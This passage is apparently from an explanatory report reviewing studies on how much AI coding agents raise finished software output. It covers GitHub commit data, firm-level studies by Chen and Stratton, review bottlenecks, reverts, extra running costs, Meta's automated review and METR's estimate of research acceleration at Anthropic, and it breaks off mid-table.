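The 180% is an average of individual percentage gains, in which occasional programmers weigh as much as busy ones, so it does not mean that developers as a whole produced almost three times as much. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%. Weekly commits also don't measure speed. Unlike a timed trial, they wouldn't show whether someone who enjoys working with an agent was putting in longer hours.

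The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption (a few thousand for most of the tools), because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. It therefore misses everyone who published a first program with an agent's help. It also counts a release with one small fix the same as one with ten new features.

The average pass-through combines sharply different results for different products. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases, while users of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits with practically no change in releases. GitHub's own supervised agent also had almost no effect on releases, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the tools or the people who chose them caused these differences.

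Two checks make it less likely that adopters were simply entering a busy period. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and on Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits spiked with both tools but soon fell back, leaving no lasting effect for GitHub Pro and an increase of about 23% for Docker, far below the 109% for agents working alongside developers. A bias of Docker's size would be enough to explain the 20% rise in releases, but the two tools also had much smaller effects than AI at each later stage.

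Comparing across years also has a drawback. If something else made developers more active in 2025 but not in 2024, such as a better chatbot that adopters already used, the study would attribute the increase to the agents.

The effect on commits also grew as the models improved. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, it rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. All the adopters in the study started by the end of 2025, and its data end in March 2026, so today's agents probably increase the amount of code by more than the study measured, though releases may not have kept up.

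Published software may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces, where the number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025, steeply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play and barely on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share did not attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional apps are poor, or people need time to discover them. Faster code review would help with poor apps only if reviewers rejected weak ideas as well as faulty code, and it would not obviously help people discover new apps.

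### Why doubling the code does not double the output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. Developers write lines of code in files and save their edits as commits. They bundle the commits into pull requests, which build up a project until it is ready for release. Each stage combines output from the previous stage with further effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions.

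Where an agent produces the work of a stage, that work is useful only if people review it. The model writes the useful amount as

min(a, φh),

where a is what the agent produces, h is the human time spent reviewing it, and φ is the amount of agent output that one unit of review time can cover. If an agent opens 20 pull requests and the available two hours of review cover eight of them, the other twelve add nothing. Verification cost enters the model through φ, which rises when checking becomes easier.

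The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders. Above 1, plenty of one can largely replace the other. Demirer and colleagues find that σ = 0.25 fits their results. At that value, if human effort became 1% more expensive relative to code, firms trying to keep costs down would raise their ratio of code to human effort by only about 0.25%.

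When the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming code: a small increase of 1% in the code raises the stage's output by θ percent. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Take θ = 0.5, so that code and human effort start with equal weights. These weights are purely illustrative. If an agent doubles the code, the stage's output grows by the factor

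(0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

a gain of 21%. With unlimited code the first term vanishes, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. The first doubling therefore brings four fifths of everything that additional code could ever achieve at this stage. If the following stages have the same weights, the 21% shrinks to about 9% at the next one and 4% at the one after that.

The doubling also makes human effort more valuable. Before it, 10% more effort at this stage would have raised the stage's output by less than 5%. After it, the same extra effort lifts the total gain from 21% to 32%. A firm in this position should move people from writing code to reviewing it. The formula holds human effort fixed, a simplification Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, so it understates how much a firm can gain from agents if it reorganizes.

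The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code would double output at this stage rather than raise it by 26%.

The model predicts that most of the gain will be lost in the first stages after the agent's own. The autocomplete results roughly fit this prediction, with increases of 228% in lines of code, 51% in files, 36% in commits and 10% in releases. But padded code would also produce a large drop between lines and files. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity of 0.25 to fit the shrinking gains, so it isn't independent evidence that scarce human effort caused them to shrink. That evidence would have to come from studying review itself.

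### Firms before and after they adopt agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to analyze the work of their engineering teams. The data link code and reviews to tasks in Jira, a widely used task tracker, where engineers mark a task as resolved once the work is live. The two Harvard economists updated the paper on November 14, 2026, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results, which cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

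Woodruff reports that after firms adopted agents, engineers wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests. Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline, meaning close to the usual threshold for telling an effect from chance. The time from submitting a change to its approval grew by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, the review then took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change.

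The August version had gone around the trade press as evidence that agents produce no additional software. The two versions differ as follows.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The November data include five more months, in which agents improved and engineers probably used them more. The sample also has 63 fewer firms. Either change could have raised the estimates, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

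The August and November results for finished work don't necessarily conflict. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%. If "borderline" in November means that zero lies near the edge of the confidence interval, the interval runs from around zero to around 27%, so a true effect of 10%, for example, would be compatible with both results. The best estimate did rise, from roughly nothing in August to a moderate gain in November.

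These gains in code are far smaller than the 180% rise in commits among GitHub developers, mainly because Chen and Stratton measure the change across a whole firm after it adopts agents, including engineers who don't use them. If a quarter of a firm's engineers double their output and the rest produce as much as before, the firm's output rises by 25%.

Chen and Stratton's method relies on firms adopting at different times for reasons unrelated to growth. They argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots take some firms much longer than others, regardless of their growth prospects. This is plausible, but Raymond and Dillon found that adopters were already growing faster. If the same is true of firms that adopt agents, the true gain in resolved issues is smaller than 13.7%.

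Counting issues would also understate the gain if agents led firms to take on larger ones. In the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change after adoption.

Reviews may take longer because there are more changes to review or because each change needs more work. The August data suggest that the second cause is at least partly responsible. The French news report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* notes that requests for revisions nearly doubled. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated trade article, adds that pull requests did not get larger and concludes that the drafts got worse. If so, hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. But firms may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton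 that the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. Such a rule would make reviews take longer even if the drafts were as good as before.

New reviewers would be slow to help in any case, because people mostly review code they know. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. In an interview quoted by Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer describes a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer reviewed the junior's work about once a week.

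### Does review erase the gain?

In October, Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reported the August result under a headline that ruled out even a small increase. The French report went further and said that slower review entirely cancels the time saved in writing code. The claim can mean that output doesn't rise, that review uses up the hours saved on coding, or that finished work arrives later, and the evidence differs for each.

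The best current estimate is that part of the gain in code passes through to output. The 13.7% gain in resolved issues is 31% as large as the 44% gain in code and 38% as large as the gain in pull requests. Because the interval around the 13.7% is wide, the true share of the gain in code could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. Zero is still possible, but the August version didn't show that there was no increase, only that it couldn't detect one.

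The November version estimates that time spent on coding fell by 22.7% and time spent on review rose by 43.4%. The second percentage is larger, but it applies to fewer hours. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 6 reviewing. She now spends 4.5 fewer hours coding and 2.6 more reviewing, so the extra review uses up a little over half of the time she saved. It would use up all of it only if she had already been reviewing for about 10.5 hours a week. If the firm instead keeps total hours constant by moving people from coding to review, its only gain is the additional output.

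An average like this can hide much heavier burdens, and at one company the load on reviewers doubled.

Firms could take part of the gain as slower hiring instead of more output. Raymond and Dillon found that buying Copilot cut the hiring of technical staff by 29% among firms whose contract review had prompted the purchase. Copilot was then still mostly an autocomplete and chat tool. The firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical headcount did not change within the first year. In their August version, Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect of agents on employment. Neither study's count of finished work would capture savings from slower hiring.

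Delay is the best-documented burden of review, but a longer wait reduces output only while the wait is growing. Suppose a firm finishes 50 changes a week, and approval goes from taking two days to taking 3.1. The firm finishes about 11 fewer changes in total during the transition, then returns to 50 a week, with each change finished about a day later than before. A 56% longer wait doesn't mean 56% more work, though customers do get fixes later and authors have to return to code they have half forgotten.

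The November estimates suggest that most of the added time is spent waiting. Review labor rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labor per pull request rose by only about 6%, though this is a rough calculation from two separate estimates. The labor figure may be too low, because comments per change rose by 38.6% and people need time to write comments. AI reviewers, which almost four in five of the firms had adopted, could explain some of that rise, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

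The November version shows longer reviews and no significant change in bug reports per developer. After reading it, Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim that most teams keep reviews short by approving changes without reading them. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts don't measure outages.

### What vendors' own data add

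Companies that sell developer tools publish larger figures, usually drawn from their customers' activity and without the comparison group needed to show cause. The most widely quoted come from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. In June 2025 it reported on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. According to *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks. Their pull requests were 154% larger, review time was 91% longer, and bugs were up 9%.

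These figures come from Faros AI, though people often credit them to DORA, Google's research program on software delivery. The mix-up probably arose because Faros AI also reported that the organizations' "DORA metrics" stayed flat. DORA developed these metrics, which measure how quickly and reliably a team releases software, but anyone can use them.

The Faros AI data show the same broad pattern as the two academic studies, with a large gain in code and a smaller one in completed tasks. But teams that use AI heavily may have been faster or busier to begin with. The 91% increase in review time more plausibly measures elapsed time, including waiting, than extra labor. If every review took 91% more of a person's time and there were 98% more reviews, reviewers would be spending almost four times as many hours as before. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address*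 (2026) repeats a later Faros AI figure, a 441% increase in median review time. The article is marketing, and a jump of that size may reflect a different sample or definition as much as slower reviewers.

GitClear, another analytics company, found that heavy AI users produced around four times as much code but only about 12% more delivered value. According to *Agentic Code Review*, GitClear's Bill Harding concedes that some of the 12% is due to stronger developers being more common among the AI users. Difference-in-differences is meant to remove this selection problem.

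Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests and builds, are more useful because they show unfinished work piling up. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main branch when ready. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI's earlier data, from 28 million automated runs, showed heavy activity on feature branches but flat or falling throughput on the main branch. CircleCI's newsletter reported an improvement in October 2026. According to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), feature-branch activity had grown by 40% since the first quarter and main-branch activity by 17%. Fewer main-branch runs were failing, and developers fixed failures sooner.

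Those figures describe one company's customers and have no comparison group, but they changed in the same direction as the Harvard estimates did between August and November. In both, more of the additional code was reaching finished software by the summer of 2026, though still well under half of it.

### Two projections for 2031

Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, an average of about 10% a year, and then levels off, according to Woodruff. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, an average of about 35% a year.

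Once code is plentiful, more of it adds almost nothing, which causes both the plateau and the 26% ceiling in the worked example. The slow scenario still leaves a gain of more than half, so it doesn't support the idea that review wipes out the benefit. It suggests instead that firms would miss most of their potential growth if review stayed unchanged.

Both numbers are extrapolations to 2031 of relationships from the first years of agents, not forecasts, and small changes in how well code can substitute for human effort change the ceiling a great deal. Review may well get faster. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks too.

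Reviews can get faster because changes are smaller, tests are better and explanations are clearer, or because people approve changes they haven't read. Woodruff warns that the 341% will put pressure on companies to approve changes unread. The time to approval falls in both cases, and a company may not learn which one it chose until a fault turns up in running software months later.

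## Records from inside single companies

A company with detailed records can see whether its reviews sped up because the code became easier to check or because people stopped reading it. Its code-hosting system logs every review, including whether the reviewer wrote a comment or only pressed "approve". Its AI tools log who used them, when and how much. Studies across many firms usually use less detailed data.

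One company's results may not hold elsewhere, especially since the companies that share such records tend to be keen on AI. As in the cross-firm studies, nobody assigned AI use at random. The logs also miss some AI use. At the first company below, 36 of the 113 developers logged as never having used AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company itself had labeled as AI-written.

### An order to double output

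In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

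The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then grew as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026.

The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. Better models or AI reviewers that affected everyone could explain it, but so could something unrelated to AI. If the researchers' preferred method is right, AI therefore multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.1. Two stricter methods gave an average gain after adoption of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero.

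The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while average users gained 5% to 26% and light users gained nothing. People with a lot of suitable work may both use agents heavily and finish more, so light users would not necessarily triple their output by using agents more.

People also don't seem to have split changes into several pull requests to meet the official target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code.

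The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests were additional, and each of those cost about $61 in tokens. That is cheap if it replaces even an hour of an engineer's work, but the $61 doesn't include the time people spent on review.

### Twice the load on each reviewer

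The number of pull requests at this company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide how the amount of reviewing changed. The table applies them to a company that started with 100 pull requests a month.

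| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People kept reviewing, and commented on about two thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that went through without any human review grew ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment almost tripled. Approving without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a good change may not need any. Some changes also skipped human review because the company began letting AI reviewers approve certain changes late in the period.

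Pull requests that still received a written human review did not merge faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank mainly because fewer changes went through written human review.

Other companies report the same pressure. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30%, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and reviews slowed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, so the number of lines to review per developer roughly tripled. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes that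 colleagues reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the paper doesn't give the figures.

Reviewing an AI-written change may also take more work than reviewing a handwritten one. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, covering 3.52 million changes at a large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company, but its authors all work at Google. As code is written, the company's editing tools record whether a person or an AI tool produced each piece, so the researchers didn't have to guess afterward.

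AI-generated changes to C++ code drew 1.39 times as many review comments as human-written ones and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are objections the author has to resolve before merging. They also took 1.19 times as long to merge.

These ratios don't adjust for size. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones, so reviewers probably objected less often per line to the AI's code. The extra length should count against the AI if an agent needs 89 lines for a job that a person would do in 33, because the reviewer then has 56 more lines to read for the same result. It shouldn't count against the AI if developers are giving agents bigger jobs, since the longer review then covers more work.

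Data from the company with the doubling order allow a comparison that does adjust for size. Among changes of similar length by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision. That much extra review would not come close to erasing the gain in the discount-code example. The review burden at this company came mostly from the number of changes.

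### What a flat revert rate can mean

Engineers can revert a merged change that turns out to be bad, which restores the earlier code. At the company with the doubling order, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through.

The most favorable explanation is that the lost reviews weren't preventing many serious faults. Reviewers also comment on readability and design, and a change can be hard to read without needing a revert. Automated tests and AI reviewers may also have caught the faults that people used to catch.

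The revert rate can miss a rise in faults, because engineers revert a change only if they notice the fault and choose to undo the whole change. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes used to contain a serious fault, and engineers reverted 12 of them. If 30 now contain one and engineers still revert 12, because they have an agent quickly fix the other 18, the revert rate stays at 1.2% even though serious faults have risen by half.

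Some of the company's data fit this possibility. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times. The extra fixes could have repaired old faults that engineers finally had time for, or new ones that the agents had introduced. To find out which, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-labeled change. The developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. That suggests they were busier in general, not just doing more repairs. The check would miss a fault that a colleague repaired, or one that surfaced a month later.

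If the volume of changes triples and the share that gets reverted stays the same, engineers have three times as many reverts to deal with.

The evidence is enough to rule out a sudden collapse in quality at this company. It is weak on faults that surface slowly or that nobody notices, the kind that less thorough review would be most likely to miss.

In the C++ study, AI-generated changes were reverted about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, but reviewers there raised more objections. AI-generated changes also failed to build (the code could not be turned into a working program) about 1.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers caught the worst faults before release. If so, the low revert rate depended partly on reviewers' time, and a company that adopts the agents without the reviews shouldn't expect the same result.

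### Costs that start after release

Code can pass every review and still be expensive to run. Tran and colleagues tracked the computing power and memory that functions (self-contained pieces of a program) used over a year. They grouped the functions by how much editing each had received and compared those written mostly by AI with those written mostly by people.

Relative to the rest of the application, the computing cost of the AI-written functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for the human-written ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times. The AI-written functions therefore ended the year with about 5% higher computing cost and 8% higher memory use than if they had grown like the human-written ones. The figures cover only these functions, so the company's total computing bill did not necessarily rise by 5%.

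The likely cause is how the AI-generated C++ was written. It contained about twice as many explicit loops as human-written C++ and made much less use of standard library functions, which specialists have already made fast. It was also 39% more likely to trigger a warning for copying data that it could have moved instead. But this was not an experiment, so developers may have used AI more for functions that were going to become more demanding anyway.

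| Difference for AI-generated C++ | Who pays |
|---|---|
| 1.92 times as many blocking threads | The reviewer who raises them and the developer who resolves them |
| 1.39 times as many comments | The same two people |
| 1.3 times as many failed builds | The developer, who waits, and her employer, which pays for the test machines |
| 0.9 times as many reverts | A saving for engineers on call and for users |
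| About 5% more computing and 8% more memory | Whoever runs the software, for as long as it runs |

An internet company runs its own software, so the higher running costs come out of the same budget that gained from faster coding. A firm that sells programs for customers to run on their own machines passes these costs on to the customers, who are unlikely to know. The size of the extra cost depends on how heavily the code is used. For a function that costs $100 a year to run, a 5% increase is $5, less than the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. For one that costs $1 million a year, it is $50,000 every year, which no plausible saving in writing the function would offset.

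More careful review may not solve the problem. Tran and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of a review and whether inefficient code survived it. Giving the AI specific feedback worked better. In a test on 50 functions, a model given feedback on the particular inefficiencies produced 11% fewer of the targeted warnings than it did without feedback. Its efficiency score rose from 0.29 to 0.39, where 0.5 means as efficient as the original function. The rewritten functions were still worse than the originals more often than they were better.

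### Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Meta responded to its review backlog by removing people from some code reviews. Its system, RADAR, first excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. A change that passes these steps and the automated tests can go in without human review, and all other changes go to a person.

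The system has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. If each merged change would otherwise have taken a colleague ten minutes to review, the system saved about 55,000 hours. But many of the changes were routine cleanups that software had generated in bulk, and Meta might never have made some of them if a person had needed to review each one.

Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and that these changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. This doesn't prove that RADAR is safer than human review, because it was designed to pick changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. In the paper's example of the risk model's accuracy, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that tenth would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, even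 before review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. Meta could test whether skipping human review does any harm by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes.

The claimed time saving is also hard to interpret. The paper reports a median time from submission to completion "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower.

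If the system works as intended, Meta's reviewers save time that they can spend on riskier changes. Meta pays for the computing, and its users bear the risk of any fault that only a person would have spotted. The size of that risk depends on how good AI reviewers are. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe live experiments at Meta with a complementary approach that helps match high-risk changes with suitable human reviewers.

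### What engineers say costs them time

Review logs don't record the time a developer spends on an agent's attempt before discarding it. In the JetBrains study of token use, Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed an anonymous company survey that asked where people had lost time when working with AI. Of the 67 substantive answers about coding agents from technical staff, 49% described output that was wrong, poor or plausible but mistaken. Another 24% mentioned problems with setup, access or outages, 21% mentioned writing prompts and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned verifying its output. An answer could mention more than one problem.

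The 18% probably understates the burden of checking. Someone who spends an afternoon discovering that a plausible fix doesn't work may describe the problem as bad output, even though they spent that time checking the work. One respondent described the break-even point as the moment when prompting and reviewing start to take more time than the tool saves.

Most respondents didn't think they had reached it. In 91% of the evaluations of coding agents, they reported that the agent had saved them time in the past week, with a median saving of 10 hours. Those who complained about worthless output reported about as much time saved as everyone else. Self-reported estimates like these were badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial, so the 10 hours may be much too high. It is also unclear how much finished work the saved time produced, since 59%, when asked about the value of that week's tasks, chose experiments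 and learning that had not yet brought tangible value.

The 10 hours also leave out time lost to other people's use of AI. In a separate question, 55% of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have done so than others (73% compared with 50%), but they did not report larger benefits from AI. Even if the typical saving were only 3 hours, the time spent on colleagues' material would not cancel it on average, but it could easily do so for a team lead who reads a lot of other people's work and delegates little.

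### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic, which sells agents, reports the largest gains of any of these companies. It wrote in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR with which some of his colleagues disagree, tried to work out how much more research this code implies. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and their code output has since grown by a factor M while AI has not sped up the rest of their work. In the simplest standard model, their total output grows by the factor

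U = M^β.

With half of their time on coding and eight times the code, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The result barely changes whether code is a better or worse substitute for a researcher's other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift time away from coding as it got faster, so agents must have sped up coding enormously for output to grow eightfold, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup would be enough. The table gives three cases, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution.

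| σ | Speedup in coding | Time now spent on coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that a σ of 0.25 fit their GitHub data. In Kwa's model, that value would mean agents had made coding about 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. But σ needn't be the same in both studies, because Kwa's describes how researchers divide their own time, while Demirer and colleagues' describes how code passes from one stage of production to the next.

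The more serious doubt is about the eightfold figure. Under the simple formula, the gain falls below 2 if useful code grew less than fourfold. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code at Anthropic. The gain is then between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code the most. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or coding more because it has become more fun. After considering these effects, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times.

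That estimate assumes that the additional code creates no extra work for anyone. The model has no separate term for reviewing the code or repairing it later, so any such work would reduce the 2.5. Anthropic's post doesn't include an estimate of how much.

Even a large increase in each researcher's output produces a smaller increase in the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would make progress 1.8 times as fast. By that rule, 700% more code would speed up progress by about 80%, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

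Epoch AI, a research organization, has looked for similar gains at OpenAI by studying the public code of its Codex agent. Like Amy Deng at METR, it had AI models estimate how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work estimated to take an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. This method also leaves out the time reviewers spent.

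### An outside estimate of the net gain

An increase in finished results would be better evidence of gains than an increase in code, because it excludes work that fails or needs redoing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

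*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If that is right, the work of reviewing and repairing AI-written code inside Anthropic has not cancelled the gain, because any delay it caused is already reflected in the pace of progress. The estimate doesn't include faults that reach Anthropic's customers. It also doesn't measure how many hours Anthropic's engineers spend on checking, which could be large even if the company comes out ahead.

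The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work beyond free tokens, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. But METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to assess the risks of automated research,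 provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic is also an unusually favorable case. Its engineers know the agents better than almost anyone, and they can easily check whether a new model is better by using a well-defined benchmark. A company that needs to know whether a change will confuse its customers or break an old billing system has no comparable test.

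## Rework, defects and incidents after code is accepted

According to the best estimates so far, firms finish moderately more work even after review. Repairs, slower maintenance and outages after the merge could still erase that gain if they cost enough.

### What each measure counts

Researchers rarely see these costs directly, so they count events and patterns that tend to accompany them.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
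|---|---|---|
| Code survival | Agent-written lines that reach a commit or are still there later | Whether the surviving lines are right |
| Churn | Lines that someone changes or deletes soon after adding them | Whether the edit fixed a mistake or was planned |
| Reverts | Merged changes that engineers undo completely | Faults that they patch or never notice |
| Static-analysis warnings | Risky or untidy patterns that a program finds without running the code | Most faults in the logic, and whether a pattern will ever cause trouble |
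| Security findings | Patterns that an attacker might exploit | Whether an attacker can reach them |
| Change failure rate | The share of releases that fail and need urgent repair | How much each failure costs |

"Technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but slow down later changes. Most studies infer it from warnings about the code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of this research, points out that they usually judge maintainability by properties of the code and not by the effort that maintenance later took. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, measure debt by rework and review, but only what pull requests need before they are merged. They found that AI-assisted code took more rework to meet a project's standards, and that experienced core developers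 bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

### How much agent code people keep

Bhati is among the many who cite the figure that only 44% of the code agents write survives. It comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which first released about 6,000 recorded sessions in April. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and the surviving share had risen to 59.4%.

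The sessions come from developers of public projects who installed a tool that records their work with agents. The researchers replayed each agent's edits in order and tagged every line with its author. They then calculated the share of all the lines the agent had written, including those it later replaced, that remained in the commit. People deleted about 30% of the agents' lines, and the agents themselves replaced about 8%.

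All of this happened before the commit, so the figure describes how people check attempts, not what happens to accepted code. Discarding 40% of the lines also doesn't mean wasting 40% of the time, since deleting a bad draft can take seconds. The true survival rate is probably lower, because the tool doesn't capture sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely. The rise since April may reflect better agents, but the sample also grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

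Code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where people and agents both contributed. A scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the almost fully agent-written commits, 0.15 in the shared ones and 0.12 where people wrote everything. Few such problems lead to a breach, and the rates may differ partly because people use agents this way for different kinds of programs. But the share of almost fully agent-written sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

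### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University used difference-in-differences to follow whole projects after they adopted AI coding tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

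| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
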